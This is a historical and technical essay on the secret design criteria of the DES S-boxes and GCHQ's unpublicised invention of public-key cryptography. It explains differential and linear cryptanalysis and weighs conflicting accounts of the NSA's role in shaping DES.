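# The DES S-boxes, GCHQ's secret public-key cryptography and trust in withheld expert reasons

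## What was kept secret about DES and public-key cryptography?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never shared a secret send each other encrypted messages, and most of the internet's security protocols now rely on it. The published standard set out every step of DES, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen the S-boxes, the tables at the cipher's core, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked it to keep quiet. In the same years, three men at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography before the American academics who made it famous, but GCHQ did not tell the public until December 1997.

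The secret design criteria for the S-boxes strengthened DES against an attack that the open community (researchers who publish their work and have no access to classified results) did not describe in print until 1990. One of IBM's designers published the criteria in 1994. GCHQ's secret public-key schemes closely match ones that researchers at Stanford and MIT published in 1976 and 1977. The secretive experts had real knowledge in both cases, but the agencies concealed different kinds of thing, and the public was asked to rely on what it could not see only in the case of DES.

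### Ciphers, keys and attacks

A cipher turns readable text (plaintext) into ciphertext under the control of a key, which in modern ciphers is a string of bits. Changing the key changes the ciphertext, so a designer can publish the whole procedure and rely on the key alone for secrecy. DES works this way. It takes 64 bits of message at a time, mixes them with a 56-bit key over sixteen rounds, and returns 64 bits of ciphertext. Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the work was prompted by the need to protect cash machines. A cash machine asks the bank's computer for permission to pay out, and a thief who taps an unprotected line can record the message granting permission and replay it until the machine is empty.

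An attacker who lacks the key can always try every possible key until one works. This is called brute-force search, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try. A 56-bit key has $2^{56}$ possible values, about 72 million billion. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), a staff report on the NSA's part in DES, government officials estimated that their existing machinery would take 17,000 years to search them all, or roughly 134,000 keys a second. Purpose-built machines would be faster. People argued bitterly about by how much, but anyone who could do the arithmetic could take part in that argument.

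Shortcut attacks exploit some regularity in the cipher to find the key with less work than brute force. They differ in how much help the attacker needs. In a known-plaintext attack, he has some messages and their ciphertexts, perhaps because he can guess the standard opening of a bank's messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, he gets the target's own machine, with the secret key inside it, to encrypt messages he chooses. Coppersmith points out that this is generally much harder to arrange than computation on one's own equipment. Differential cryptanalysis, the attack at the centre of the DES story, is a chosen-plaintext attack. The attacker gets pairs of messages with a chosen difference encrypted and learns about the key from how the difference spreads.

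The S-boxes are the main obstacle to shortcut attacks on DES. An S-box is a fixed lookup table. Each of the eight in DES turns six input bits into four output bits, so each has 64 entries. They are also the only nonlinear part of the cipher. If the tables were linear, every bit of ciphertext would be a simple sum of message bits and key bits, and an attacker with a small amount of known plaintext could find the key by solving simultaneous equations. The cipher's security therefore depends heavily on which numbers go into the tables, but it is hard to tell from the numbers why someone chose them. An outsider can test an S-box only against the attacks he knows.

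DES uses one key for both encrypting and decrypting, so the two people need a safe way to share that key. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, explained to his colleagues at GCHQ that every existing method needed a way to send secret information without fear of interception, and that heavy secure traffic required sending a substantial amount of secret material as well. For every pair in a group of a thousand people to write privately, the group needs 499,500 different keys. Clifford Cocks, another of the GCHQ three, recalled in his slides, *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), that key management in the 1960s was very labour-intensive and that there were real worries about security as networks grew.

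Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret beforehand. Each user has two mathematically related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Ellis, who had the idea first, called it non-secret encryption.

### The agencies and their motives

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, was the civilian body that set computer standards for the US government. Around 1970 it decided that federal agencies needed a common cipher for unclassified data, and it asked the NSA for help because the NSA had the expertise. Senate staff found that the National Science Foundation regarded the NSA as the only place in government with competent cryptologists. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, NBS and NSA staff met in early 1973,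 before NBS had invited any proposals. The NSA later evaluated the candidates, and some of its technical staff moved to NBS's new computer security programme. IBM supplied the winning design.

The NSA has two conflicting jobs, reading foreign traffic and protecting American traffic. A cipher good enough for an American bank is also good enough for a foreign ministry that buys the same chip. Kahn (1979), in *Cryptology Goes Public*, wrote that a miniature debate "seems" to have broken out inside the agency over DES. In his account, the codebreakers wanted a cipher weak enough for them to solve when foreigners used it, while the codemakers wanted anything they certified for Americans to be truly good. Kahn, a journalist and historian of codes, was describing a secret debate from outside, so his account is tentative, though the conflict between the agency's two jobs is clear without an inside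 source.

An agency that wanted only strong ciphers would still have reason to keep quiet about what makes them strong, because explaining a defence reveals the attack it guards against. Coppersmith gives this as the reason for the silence over DES. He says publishing the design criteria would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and reduced the American lead over other countries. Kahn makes the same point about codebreaking in general, since a country that learns how someone solved its cipher can repair it.

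GCHQ has the same double job. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, describes its protective side, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), as providing secure codes for the government and armed forces. Ellis worked there. His 1987 memoir, *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, contrasts cryptographers with other scientists, who publish because their work gains its value by spreading. Ellis argues that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it, so its professionals work in closed communities and normally release a secret only for the historical record, once continued secrecy brings no further benefit.

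### Chronology

The table combines both episodes in one timeline. The dates of the internal British papers come from the reference list in Ellis's memoir. Bomgardner describes the NSA memorandum in *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's own history centre.

| Date | Event | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | Ellis's report argues that encryption without a shared secret is possible in theory | Secret |
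| 15 May 1973 | NBS invites proposals for a standard cipher; none proves suitable | Public |
| 20 November 1973 | Cocks writes up the first workable scheme, essentially the later RSA | Secret |
| 21 January 1974 | Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ writes up a different scheme | Secret |
| By 1974 | IBM's designers know of differential cryptanalysis | Secret |
| 27 August 1974 | NBS repeats its invitation; IBM responds | Public |
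| 17 March 1975 | NBS publishes the proposed DES for comment | Cipher public, design criteria withheld |
| June 1976 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford present the idea of public-key cryptography, without a working scheme | Public |
| 10 August 1976 | Williamson writes up a simpler scheme, which he had found in autumn 1974 | Secret |
| August and September 1976 | NBS holds two workshops on DES | Public |
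| 15 October 1976 | An NSA memorandum concludes that non-secret encryption is a secret no longer | Secret |
| November 1976 | Diffie and Hellman publish a working scheme, the same as Williamson's simpler one in all but detail | Public |
| 15 January 1977 | NBS issues DES as a federal standard | Cipher public, design criteria withheld |
| April 1977 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT circulate RSA | Public |
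| April 1978 | The Senate committee publishes its staff's summary on DES | Summary public, full study classified |
| 1987 | Ellis writes his memoir; CESG keeps it internal | Secret |
| 1990 | Sean Murphy publishes differential cryptanalysis in an attack on another cipher; Eli Biham and Shamir soon follow with papers of their own | Public |
| May 1994 | Coppersmith publishes the DES design criteria | Public |
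| December 1997 | CESG begins releasing the GCHQ papers | Public |

Accounts differ on a few of these dates. The Senate staff put the second DES workshop in September 1977, but NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, an official history, puts both workshops in 1976, which is more plausible because NBS issued the standard in January 1977. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, dates the British release to 1 December 1997. It had certainly happened by 16 December, when Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, directed a cryptography mailing list to CESG's web page.

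The rediscovery lag, the time between a secret discovery and its independent publication by outsiders, was under three and a half years for Cocks's scheme and about sixteen for differential cryptanalysis. The content of GCHQ's secret also changed. From 1977 anyone could read how public-key cryptography worked, and GCHQ was hiding only that its own people had discovered it first. *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (Gutmann, 1997) reproduces, on the same mailing list, an introduction in which CESG later explained that it had decided "on balance" to keep Ellis's memoir internal and had afterwards felt no urgency to publish it. That is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the one Coppersmith gives for DES.

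### Discoveries, reasons and weaknesses

A secret discovery is knowledge that its holder does not share. A withheld reason is one that someone says they have for a claim or recommendation but does not disclose, so it requires an audience that has to decide how to respond. A hidden weakness is a flaw in the thing recommended. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that someone put there deliberately so that those who know of it can read the traffic (critics of DES in the 1970s said "trap door").

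GCHQ kept a discovery secret. Ellis's 1970 typescript is marked SECRET, and the public did not know there was anything to ask about. GCHQ was not using non-secret encryption to promote a product to outsiders, and it made no claim that they had to accept or reject. Critics can fault it for keeping useful mathematics from the world or for denying three people credit for their best work, but not for asking for unearned trust. When it finally claimed publicly to have been first, it published supporting papers, and Schneier reported a few months later that experts accepted the claim.

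DES came with a recommendation that was meant for the public from the start. The National Bureau of Standards' invitation, *Cryptographic Algorithms for Protecting Computer Data During Transmission and Dormant Storage* (1973), sought ciphers for both commercial and non-defence government use. Federal organisations were to use the finished standard whenever they specified cryptographic protection for sensitive data, and Kahn adds that private firms had to use it too when they exchanged encrypted messages with those agencies. The NSA certified that DES was, to the best of its knowledge, free of statistical or mathematical weaknesses. When people at the second workshop objected that they could not assess the cipher fully without all the design criteria, IBM replied that the NSA's testing had turned up sensitive information and that the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss it in public. Outsiders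 therefore knew that a reason existed and that they would not hear it. They were left with deference, which means adopting the experts' judgement because the experts hold it, without having assessed the grounds.

DES also involved a secret discovery, differential cryptanalysis. A designer who knows this attack can choose S-boxes that resist it, or S-boxes that pass every published test but are vulnerable to it. Coppersmith wrote in 1994 that the secrecy had protected hidden strengths and took care to deny that it had covered hidden weaknesses, but a bank deciding in 1978 whether to buy DES chips did not have his paper. It had eight tables of unexplained numbers, a certificate from an agency with an interest in reading other people's traffic, and IBM's word that the NSA wanted the explanation kept private. The bank could have been given all of this with a backdoored DES too.

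## What attack did the DES S-boxes resist?

In 1978, the bank could not tell a strengthened DES from a sabotaged one. But the eight tables have not changed since, so anyone can test them against attacks that researchers published later, and the results are evidence of what the designers knew. The tables resist differential cryptanalysis well, and they are far too orderly for that to be luck. They are noticeably weaker against linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi first presented in 1993.

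### One round of DES

DES splits each 64-bit block into two 32-bit halves and puts them through sixteen rounds. It also shuffles the bits at the start and unshuffles them at the end, but this doesn't affect the attack. The basic operation is exclusive or, written XOR or $\oplus$, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. XORing with the same string twice restores the original, so $(A \oplus B) \oplus B = A$.

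Coppersmith numbers the message halves $m_0, m_1, m_2$ and so on. Each round makes a new half from the previous two:

$$m_{i+1} = m_{i-1} \oplus f(k_i, m_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is a selection of 48 of the 56 key bits, different in each round, and $f$ is the scrambling function that contains the S-boxes. The receiver, who has the key, recomputes $f$ and XORs the result out to recover $m_{i-1}$. Decryption works for any function $f$, but the cipher is secure only if $f$ is chosen well.

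In DES, $f$ first takes six consecutive bits of the 32-bit half for each of the eight S-boxes. These groups total 48 bits, so they overlap. Each box shares its two left-hand bits with one neighbour and its two right-hand bits with the other, and only its middle two bits are unshared. DES then XORs the 48 bits with the round's 48 key bits and looks up each group of six in its S-box, which returns four bits. A fixed rearrangement, the permutation P, then spreads the 32 output bits so that each box's output goes to several different boxes in the next round.

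### How a difference gets past the key

An attacker who tries to follow one message through this soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. In differential cryptanalysis he follows two messages at once and looks only at the difference between them, meaning their XOR. If the two encryptions bring the bits $a$ and $b$ to an S-box and the key bits there are $k$, then the difference between the two inputs is

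$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

Because the key cancels out, the attacker knows the difference that enters the S-box without knowing either input. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) shows that differences also pass completely predictably through the sharing of bits between boxes, the permutation P and the XOR between halves, so the attacker loses certainty only at the S-boxes.

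The attacker can still partly predict the difference that comes out of an S-box. For a given input difference, the 64 possible inputs to an S-box form 32 pairs, and each pair produces one of sixteen output differences. An even box would produce each output difference for two pairs. Coppersmith's example is the input difference 110100 at the first S-box of DES. Only eight of the sixteen output differences occur, and one of them, 0010, occurs for 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker who predicts 0010 will be right a quarter of the time.

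An attacker can use the same unevenness to find key bits. In Biham and Shamir's example, the attacker knows the bits that arrive at the first S-box in two encryptions before the key is XORed in, 000001 and 110101, and knows that the S-box outputs differ by 1101. The input difference is again 110100. Only eight of the 64 possible inputs are compatible with these differences, and XORing each of them with 000001 gives eight candidates for the six key bits. A second pair, with arriving bits 100001 and 010101 and an output difference of 0011, leaves six candidates. Only 010111 and 100011 are on both lists. They differ by 110100, so no further pair with that input difference can separate them, but a pair with another difference can.

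This would be enough to break a cipher of two or three rounds. In a longer one, the attacker sees only the messages going in and the ciphertexts coming out, so he has to guess the difference just before the end. He does this by working out in advance a likely pattern of differences from round to round. The probability of the whole pattern is roughly the product of the probabilities at each S-box involved. He then obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages with the right starting difference. Most pairs don't follow the pattern, and the key values they yield are scattered at random. The few that follow it completely always include the true key bits among their candidates, so with enough pairs the true value appears more often than the others.

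### The design criteria

IBM's designers knew this method as the "T attack". They could defend against it by limiting how predictable any one S-box was and by forcing every pattern to pass through many S-boxes. Coppersmith calls an S-box active in a round if the difference reaching it is not zero. An inactive box doesn't reduce the attacker's chance of success, because identical inputs always give identical outputs.

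S-1, one of the criteria that Coppersmith published, only sets the size of the S-boxes, which was the largest that would fit on a single chip with the rest of DES in 1974. The other criteria are as follows.

| Criterion | In plain words |
|---|---|
| S-2 | No single output bit comes close to being an XOR of some of the input bits |
| S-3 | With the two outermost input bits held fixed, the sixteen settings of the other four give sixteen different outputs |
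| S-4 | Changing one input bit changes at least two output bits |
| S-5 | Changing exactly the two middle input bits changes at least two output bits |
| S-6 | Changing the first two input bits and leaving the last two alone always changes the output, whatever happens in the middle |
| S-7 | For any input difference except zero, at most 8 of the 32 pairs share an output difference |
| S-8 | The boxes stand in an order that makes the attacker's best three-box pattern as unlikely as possible |
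| P-1 | Two of a box's four output bits go to middle inputs in the next round, and two go to inputs that neighbouring boxes share |
| P-2 | The four output bits of a box reach six different boxes, and no two of them reach the same one |
| P-3 | If one box feeds a middle input of another, the second does not feed a middle input of the first |

S-7 limits an attacker's chance of predicting an active box's output difference to at most 1/4, and the example of 110100 reaches that limit. A pattern with $n$ active boxes therefore has a probability of at most about $(1/4)^n$.

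Most of the remaining rules increase $n$. Suppose the attacker keeps just one box active in some round. Its neighbours are then inactive, so the bits it shares with them cannot differ, and the whole input difference must be in its two middle bits. By S-4 or S-5, at least two output bits change. Each must appear as a difference in the round before or the round after, and P-2 sends them to different boxes. The attacker would do best to continue with one active box in every round, but P-3 rules that out.

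The attacker would do better if the difference disappeared inside $f$, so that two different inputs gave the same output. Criterion S-3 prevents this when only one box is active, and S-3 and S-6 together prevent it when two adjacent boxes are active. Coppersmith works through the cases this way and concludes that an average of at least 1.6 boxes are active per round, except in one kind of pattern, which uses three active boxes.

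### The best pattern and what it costs

When three adjacent S-boxes are active, their outputs can match in the two encryptions even though their inputs differ. If they match, $f$ adds no difference to the other half of the message. That half, which is the same in both encryptions, is the input to $f$ in the next round, so the outputs of $f$ are certain to match there. In the round after that, the original difference returns to the same three boxes. The pattern therefore repeats every two rounds, and the attacker relies on chance in only one of them.

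The best such loop in DES uses the first three S-boxes, with input differences 000011, 110010 and 101100. Their outputs agree for 7, 4 and 5 of the 32 pairs respectively, so the probability that all three agree is

$$\frac{7}{32} \times \frac{4}{32} \times \frac{5}{32} = \frac{35}{8192} \approx \frac{1}{234}$$

If S-7 had been the only limit, each of the three probabilities could have been as high as 1/4, and the attacker would then have succeeded one time in 64. The designers added S-8 because they had seen how useful this loop would be to an attacker, and they reduced the worst case to 35/8192, or about one in 234. Biham and Shamir built their attack on the same loop.

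Thirteen rounds of the loop contain seven that are free and six that cost 1/234 each:

$$\left(\frac{1}{234}\right)^6 \approx 2^{-47.2}$$

But DES has sixteen rounds, and the attacker uses the last two to extract the key, which leaves one round too many. Running the loop again would lower the probability to $2^{-55.1}$ and make the attack slower than brute force, which a symmetry in DES cuts from $2^{56}$ to about $2^{55}$ trials. Biham and Shamir instead put the extra round at the beginning and encrypted messages in carefully arranged batches. A batch of $2^{13}$ messages contains $2^{24}$ usable pairs, and in $2^{12}$ of those the first round produces the difference required for the loop. Since each message belongs to many pairs, the extra round does not lower the probability.

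Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* announced its attack as the first known to beat exhaustive search on full DES. The attack needs about $2^{47}$ chosen plaintexts. A simple test discards more than 99.9% of the ciphertexts as soon as they arrive, and the remaining work is quick, at about $2^{37}$ encryptions.

The obstacle to the attack is collecting the data. It needs $2^{47}$ chosen plaintexts, which is 512 times fewer than the $2^{56}$ trials of brute force, but those trials run on the attacker's own machines, while the victim's machine would have to encrypt the chosen plaintexts. The plaintexts come to more than $10^{15}$ bytes, and a device handling a million blocks a second would need about five years of doing nothing else to encrypt them. Coppersmith calls a one-for-one comparison of plaintexts with trials misleading and the attack infeasible.

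Biham and Shamir were a little less dismissive. They pointed out that changing keys often is no protection, because the attack works just as well when the ciphertexts come from many different keys. They also pointed out that $2^{40}$ chosen plaintexts, fewer than the full attack needs, would still find a key about 1% of the time. That matters to a bank, since a thief needs to forge only one large transfer. But $2^{40}$ is still about a trillion chosen messages, so Coppersmith's practical verdict seems right.

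### What happens when the S-boxes change

Biham and Shamir altered DES in various ways and worked out how many chosen plaintexts their attack would then need. These results do not depend on anyone's recollection, which matters because Coppersmith gave his explanation only after they had published the attack, and an interested party could falsely claim to have known about it already.

| Version of DES | Chosen plaintexts needed | Reduction |
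|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | $2^{47}$ | |
| Random S-boxes | $2^{21}$ | 67 million times |
| S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables | $2^{26}$ | 2 million times |
| One entry of one S-box changed | $2^{33}$ | 16,000 times |
| Same S-boxes in a particular different order | $2^{38}$ | 512 times |
| Random S-boxes in which every row is a permutation | $2^{44}$ to $2^{48}$ | 8 times to none |

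With random S-boxes, the attacker needs about 17 megabytes of chosen text, compared with a million gigabytes for real DES. Biham and Shamir explain that a random box has, with probability about 0.998, two inputs that differ only in its private middle bits and give the same output, so the attacker can run the loop with one active box instead of three. Changing a single entry in a real S-box can have the same effect. In their example, setting the third entry in the first row of the first S-box equal to the first entry creates a loop with a probability of 1/32.

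The last row of the table shows that the comparison with random boxes, taken alone, overstates the designers' skill. Each S-box of DES has four rows, and each row contains every number from 0 to 15 exactly once, as S-3 requires. When Biham and Shamir filled the rows at random but kept that property, most of the resulting ciphers were about as hard to attack as DES, and the strongest were slightly harder. So a large part of the gap between DES and random boxes comes from one feature that anybody could see in the tables published in 1975.

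In *DES S-box Generator*, De Meyer and Vaudenay listed every arrangement of the numbers 0 to 15 that satisfies the parts of S-4 and S-5 that apply within a row. There are 60,834,432 of them out of about 21 trillion possible arrangements, or roughly one in 344,000. All 32 rows of the DES S-boxes are on the list. Random choice would almost never produce that result, even if it were limited to permutations, so whoever chose these tables used something very like the published rules. Without that limit, there are $2^{256}$ possible boxes with six bits in and four out, according to Loebenberger and Nüsken.

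The rules don't by themselves show why the designers chose them. A designer who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis might want a small change in the input to make a larger change in the output, simply because good ciphers mix their input well. Outsiders could also see many of the rules without seeing the attack they were for. Coppersmith credits a 1976 Stanford report, by Hellman, Diffie and others, with finding some of them by reverse engineering. The list of known rules in Biham and Shamir's book includes versions of S-2, S-4, S-5 and S-6, but not S-7 or S-8, the two that are directly about how often a difference recurs.

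The order of the boxes is better evidence, because a designer who only wanted good mixing would have no reason to prefer one order over another. If S-boxes 1, 7 and 4 were moved next to each other, with their contents unchanged, an attacker could use a loop with a probability of about 1/73, compared with 1/234 in the real order. For *On correlation between the order of S-boxes and the strength of DES*, Matsui (1995) wrote a program that finds the best differential pattern for any order. He concluded that the actual order was well arranged against differential cryptanalysis, though not the best possible. Coppersmith's account is hard to doubt given this evidence and the fact that the worst case under S-8 is the same pattern that outsiders later found and used.

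DES also resists the attack better than Lucifer, the earlier IBM cipher it grew out of. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of Lucifer with 24 pairs of ciphertexts, while DES reduced to eight rounds takes about 16,000 chosen plaintexts. This is consistent with the team learning about the attack between the two designs, though other differences between the ciphers may also contribute to the gap.

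The row for perfectly even tables shows that designing resistant S-boxes was hard even for people who knew the attack. After Biham and Shamir published their first results, several researchers proposed S-boxes in which every output difference was equally likely, an apparent remedy for an attack that exploits unevenness. But such a box produces an output difference of zero as often as any other, so the attacker can run his loop through one active box with a probability of 1/16. This makes the cipher about two million times easier to attack. The IBM team had understood that the zero differences were the ones to worry about.

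The DES designers, working with the much slower computers of the 1970s, found good S-boxes but not the best possible ones. De Meyer and Vaudenay's program takes about a minute on a laptop to produce a set that meets all the designers' criteria and some stricter ones. The best thirteen-round pattern against this set has a probability of $2^{-52.98}$, compared with $2^{-47.22}$ for the originals. De Meyer and Vaudenay estimate that around $2^{33}$ boxes satisfy their stricter criteria.

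### Linear cryptanalysis

Matsui's linear cryptanalysis is a better published attack on DES than differential cryptanalysis. It needs fewer plaintexts, and the attacker does not have to choose them.

Linear cryptanalysis uses an equation whose left side is the XOR of certain plaintext and ciphertext bits and whose right side is the XOR of certain key bits. For an ideal cipher, the two sides would be equal for exactly half of all messages. If they are equal slightly more or less often than that, the attacker can collect many messages, see which value the left side takes more often, and infer the right side, which gives him information about the key. Halving this bias quadruples the number of messages he needs. To find a biased equation for the whole cipher, he chains together biased equations for individual S-boxes, much as a differential attacker chains differences.

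S-2 gives some protection against this because it requires that no output bit be close to an XOR of input bits. But S-2 applies to each output bit separately, and an attacker can also XOR several output bits together. For the fifth S-box, De Meyer and Vaudenay report that the most biased equation for any single output bit holds for 18 or 46 of the 64 inputs, where 32 would be unbiased. If the attacker may combine output bits, the worst case is 12 or 52. In seven of the eight boxes, the most biased combination is more biased than the most biased single bit.

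Coppersmith describes a stronger rule, S-2′, which covers the combinations. He says that, as far as he recalls, it was not among the criteria, and that including it would have made DES more resistant. In his 1995 paper, Matsui found that the order of the boxes, though well arranged against differential attack, was a very weak choice against linear attack, and that rearranging them alone would have strengthened the cipher. Matsui (2018) reported in a set of slides that in 1993 his program found the best linear path through DES in a few minutes.

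Matsui also carried out his attack on full DES, which Biham and Shamir had not done with theirs. Schneier (1994), in *Linear Cryptanalysis of DES*, told a mailing list on 31 January 1994 that Matsui had presented the attack in Japan four days earlier. The attack used $2^{43}$ known plaintexts, about nine trillion, and took twelve Hewlett-Packard workstations fifty days, forty to generate the plaintexts and ciphertexts and ten to search for the key. Two equations supplied 26 of the 56 key bits, and the computers found the other 30 by trying every possibility.

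So the attack needed a sixteenth as many texts as the differential one, and any texts would do. It was still more a demonstration than a threat, because Matsui could generate nine trillion ciphertexts with the key he had, while a real attacker would have to collect them from the victim. Coppersmith, writing just as the news came out, thought that trying all the keys was still much easier.

This suggests that the designers of DES knew about differential cryptanalysis but not about linear cryptanalysis, at least in Matsui's form. Landau, a mathematician who has written on the history of DES, says that the linear attack "seems to be new". That caution is sensible, because the designers could have known of an attack and still left the tables weak against it, and the NSA may have known more than the IBM team. Shortly before their book went to press, Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential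 cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had been aware of. He refused to say, though he repeated that he believed DES was still viable.

There is at least one other gap. In 1987 Donald Davies described an attack that uses the bits shared between neighbouring S-boxes, which make their outputs slightly correlated. Biham and Shamir report that the boxes are somewhat better than random in this respect but do not look designed to minimise the correlation. Davies would have needed more samples than there are possible 64-bit blocks to get all the key information available, so the attack did not weaken DES in practice. The gap is one more sign that the hidden expertise covered particular attacks and not every attack that might be found later.

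### What outsiders lost by not knowing

The secrecy did little harm to DES itself, but it harmed people who designed other ciphers during the same years without knowing what they had to defend against.

FEAL is the clearest case. NTT, the Japanese telephone company, published it in 1987 as a fast cipher for small processors. Its structure is similar to that of DES, but its S-boxes use simple arithmetic instead of lookup tables. Each S-box adds two bytes, adds 1 in some cases, keeps the lowest eight bits of the sum, and rotates them by two places. If the top bit changes in both input bytes, the changes always cancel and the output stays the same. If it changes in only one of them, exactly one known bit of the output always changes. Some input differences in FEAL therefore lead to a particular output difference with a probability of 1, while the DES criteria allow no nonzero input difference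 to do so with a probability above 1/4.

Bert den Boer broke the original four-round version of NTT's cipher FEAL in 1988 by comparing the encryptions of related messages, which Coppersmith regards as an early appearance of some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis. According to Biham and Shamir, the attack took between 100 and 10,000 encryptions. NTT responded with an eight-round version. Sean Murphy then broke the four-round version with 20 chosen plaintexts, in the 1990 paper that put the method into print, and Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with about 128. NTT released versions with any number of rounds the user chose, and with a 128-bit key. Biham and Shamir showed that their attack was still faster than brute force for up to 31 rounds. Adding rounds and key bits was a natural response for a designer who did not know what the weakness was, but the extra rounds slowed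 a cipher meant to be fast.

Biham and Shamir recall that the four-round and eight-round versions of FEAL were both claimed to be cryptographically better than DES in several respects. By the public standards of 1987, someone could make that claim in good faith. If the DES criteria had been published, any competent reader could have checked FEAL against criterion S-7 in an afternoon.

Differential cryptanalysis also broke later designs by Ralph Merkle, who was one of the Stanford group that had studied the DES S-boxes in 1976 and among the best-informed outsiders in the world on the subject. It broke the sixteen-round form of his cipher Khafre with about 1,500 encryptions, in an hour on a personal computer. Merkle also designed Snefru, a hash function (a procedure that condenses a message into a short fingerprint), and in March 1990 he offered $1,000 to the first person to find two messages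 with the same fingerprint in its simpler version. Biham and Shamir's method finds such a pair in three minutes.

The Generalized DES Scheme (GDES) shows a different kind of loss. Ingrid Schaumüller-Bichl proposed it as a faster DES. It applied the original $f$, with the original S-boxes, to a wider block divided into more than two parts, and she claimed that this increased the speed without reducing the security. Biham and Shamir broke the recommended version with six encryptions in less than a fifth of a second. The S-boxes protect DES only because of how differences must pass between them from round to round, and GDES changed how they pass. Schaumüller-Bichl had no public explanation of the S-boxes from which she could have learned this.

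None of this proves that publication would have been the better policy. Coppersmith says the silence was meant to preserve an advantage, and weak ciphers in other countries were part of that advantage, although the public evidence here does not show that the NSA used differential cryptanalysis to read anyone's FEAL traffic. The weak ciphers also helped to reveal the secret. Biham and Shamir say in their preface that FEAL motivated the first version of their attack and Snefru motivated its extension to hash functions.

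## Who shaped DES, and were its critics wrong?

Whoever chose the S-boxes knew about differential cryptanalysis, but we can't tell from the tables who that was. In the popular account, IBM sent its cipher to the NSA, the NSA changed the S-boxes without saying why, and the academics who had suspected sabotage eventually found that the changes had made DES stronger. Bruce Schneier gave much the same account in 2004, writing that academics had taken two decades to work out that the NSA's "tweaks" had improved the cipher.

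DES is strong against the attack, but most of the people in a position to know say that IBM designed the S-boxes and the NSA advised. The idea that the NSA replaced them comes mainly from one remark by an IBM manager. The critics also complained that the key was too short. Evidence that came out later supports them on this, and the NSA had wanted an even shorter key.

### Conflicting accounts

Walter Tuchman, who managed the DES project at IBM, faced the critics at NBS's second workshop, on 21 and 22 September 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) summarises the discussion and adds written comments from the NSA. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998) gives the view from inside the NSA. Johnson wrote it for readers with security clearances, and the agency approved a redacted version for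 release in 2007. Konheim, who had managed Lucifer's inventor, Horst Feistel, at IBM Research, recalled the DES project some forty years later, in retirement, in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology*.

| Witness and date | On the S-boxes | On the key |
|---|---|---|
| Tuchman at the workshop, September 1976 | NBS published exactly what IBM submitted, and IBM alone is responsible for it | No separate account |
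| The NSA's written comments, June 1977 | IBM designed the algorithm and the NSA evaluated it | Long enough for its purpose |
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, April 1978 | The NSA "indirectly assisted" and did not tamper | The NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough |
| Tuchman in the journal *Cryptologia*, October 1978 | The NSA "did not dictate a single wire" | No separate account |
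| Coppersmith, 1994 | IBM's team designed them, and the NSA gave technical advice | No account |
| Konheim, as Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* quotes him (1996) | IBM sent them to Washington and they "came back and were all different" | No account |
| Johnson, 1998 | Tuchman worked jointly with the NSA, which had an influential role | The two sides compromised on 56 bits |
| Tuchman's email, as Konheim reports it | The NSA cared most about keeping the design criteria secret | The limits of the chip decided it |

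Tuchman and Coppersmith were defending their own work, and Coppersmith warns his readers that he has strong opinions about DES. The NSA was answering an accusation of sabotage. The Senate staff had no stake in the cipher, but they depended on what IBM and the agencies told them. Johnson was not writing for the public, so he had little reason to tidy up the story, though an agency historian may be inclined to give his agency credit. Konheim had no obvious motive for his remark about the S-boxes, which makes his own employer look like a bystander, but the remark is only one sentence in someone else's book.

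Tuchman's statement at the workshop does not rule out NSA changes to the S-boxes before IBM submitted its cipher. IBM submitted it after NBS's second invitation, in August 1974. According to Johnson, the first invitation had brought in so little of use that the NSA began work on its own algorithm. Then Howard Rosenblum, the NSA's deputy director for research and engineering, discovered that Tuchman was modifying Lucifer for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a clearance and brought him in to work with it on the modification. Johnson does not date this. If it happened before the submission, the NSA could have changed any number of S-boxes and NBS would still have published what IBM submitted.

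The Senate staff went further than Tuchman had and concluded that IBM made all the pertinent decisions about the algorithm. They did not explain what they meant by indirect assistance. Advice that IBM was free to reject would fit their wording, Coppersmith's "technical advice" and Tuchman's line about the wires. It fits less well with Johnson's account of joint work. Tuchman could not have cleared this up at the time. In *Crypto*, a history of the period, the journalist Steven Levy quotes him recalling that IBM numbered its documents and locked them in safes because the government considered them classified.

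IBM also had business reasons to stay on good terms with the NSA. Konheim explains that the project grew out of a contract with Lloyds Bank in London, so IBM wanted patents abroad and permission to export. In October 1973, more than two years after IBM applied for a patent on Feistel's cipher, the government put a secrecy order on the application, then lifted it four weeks later. Victor Siber, an IBM patent lawyer at the time, suggested to Konheim that the government might have used the order to gain a bargaining advantage.

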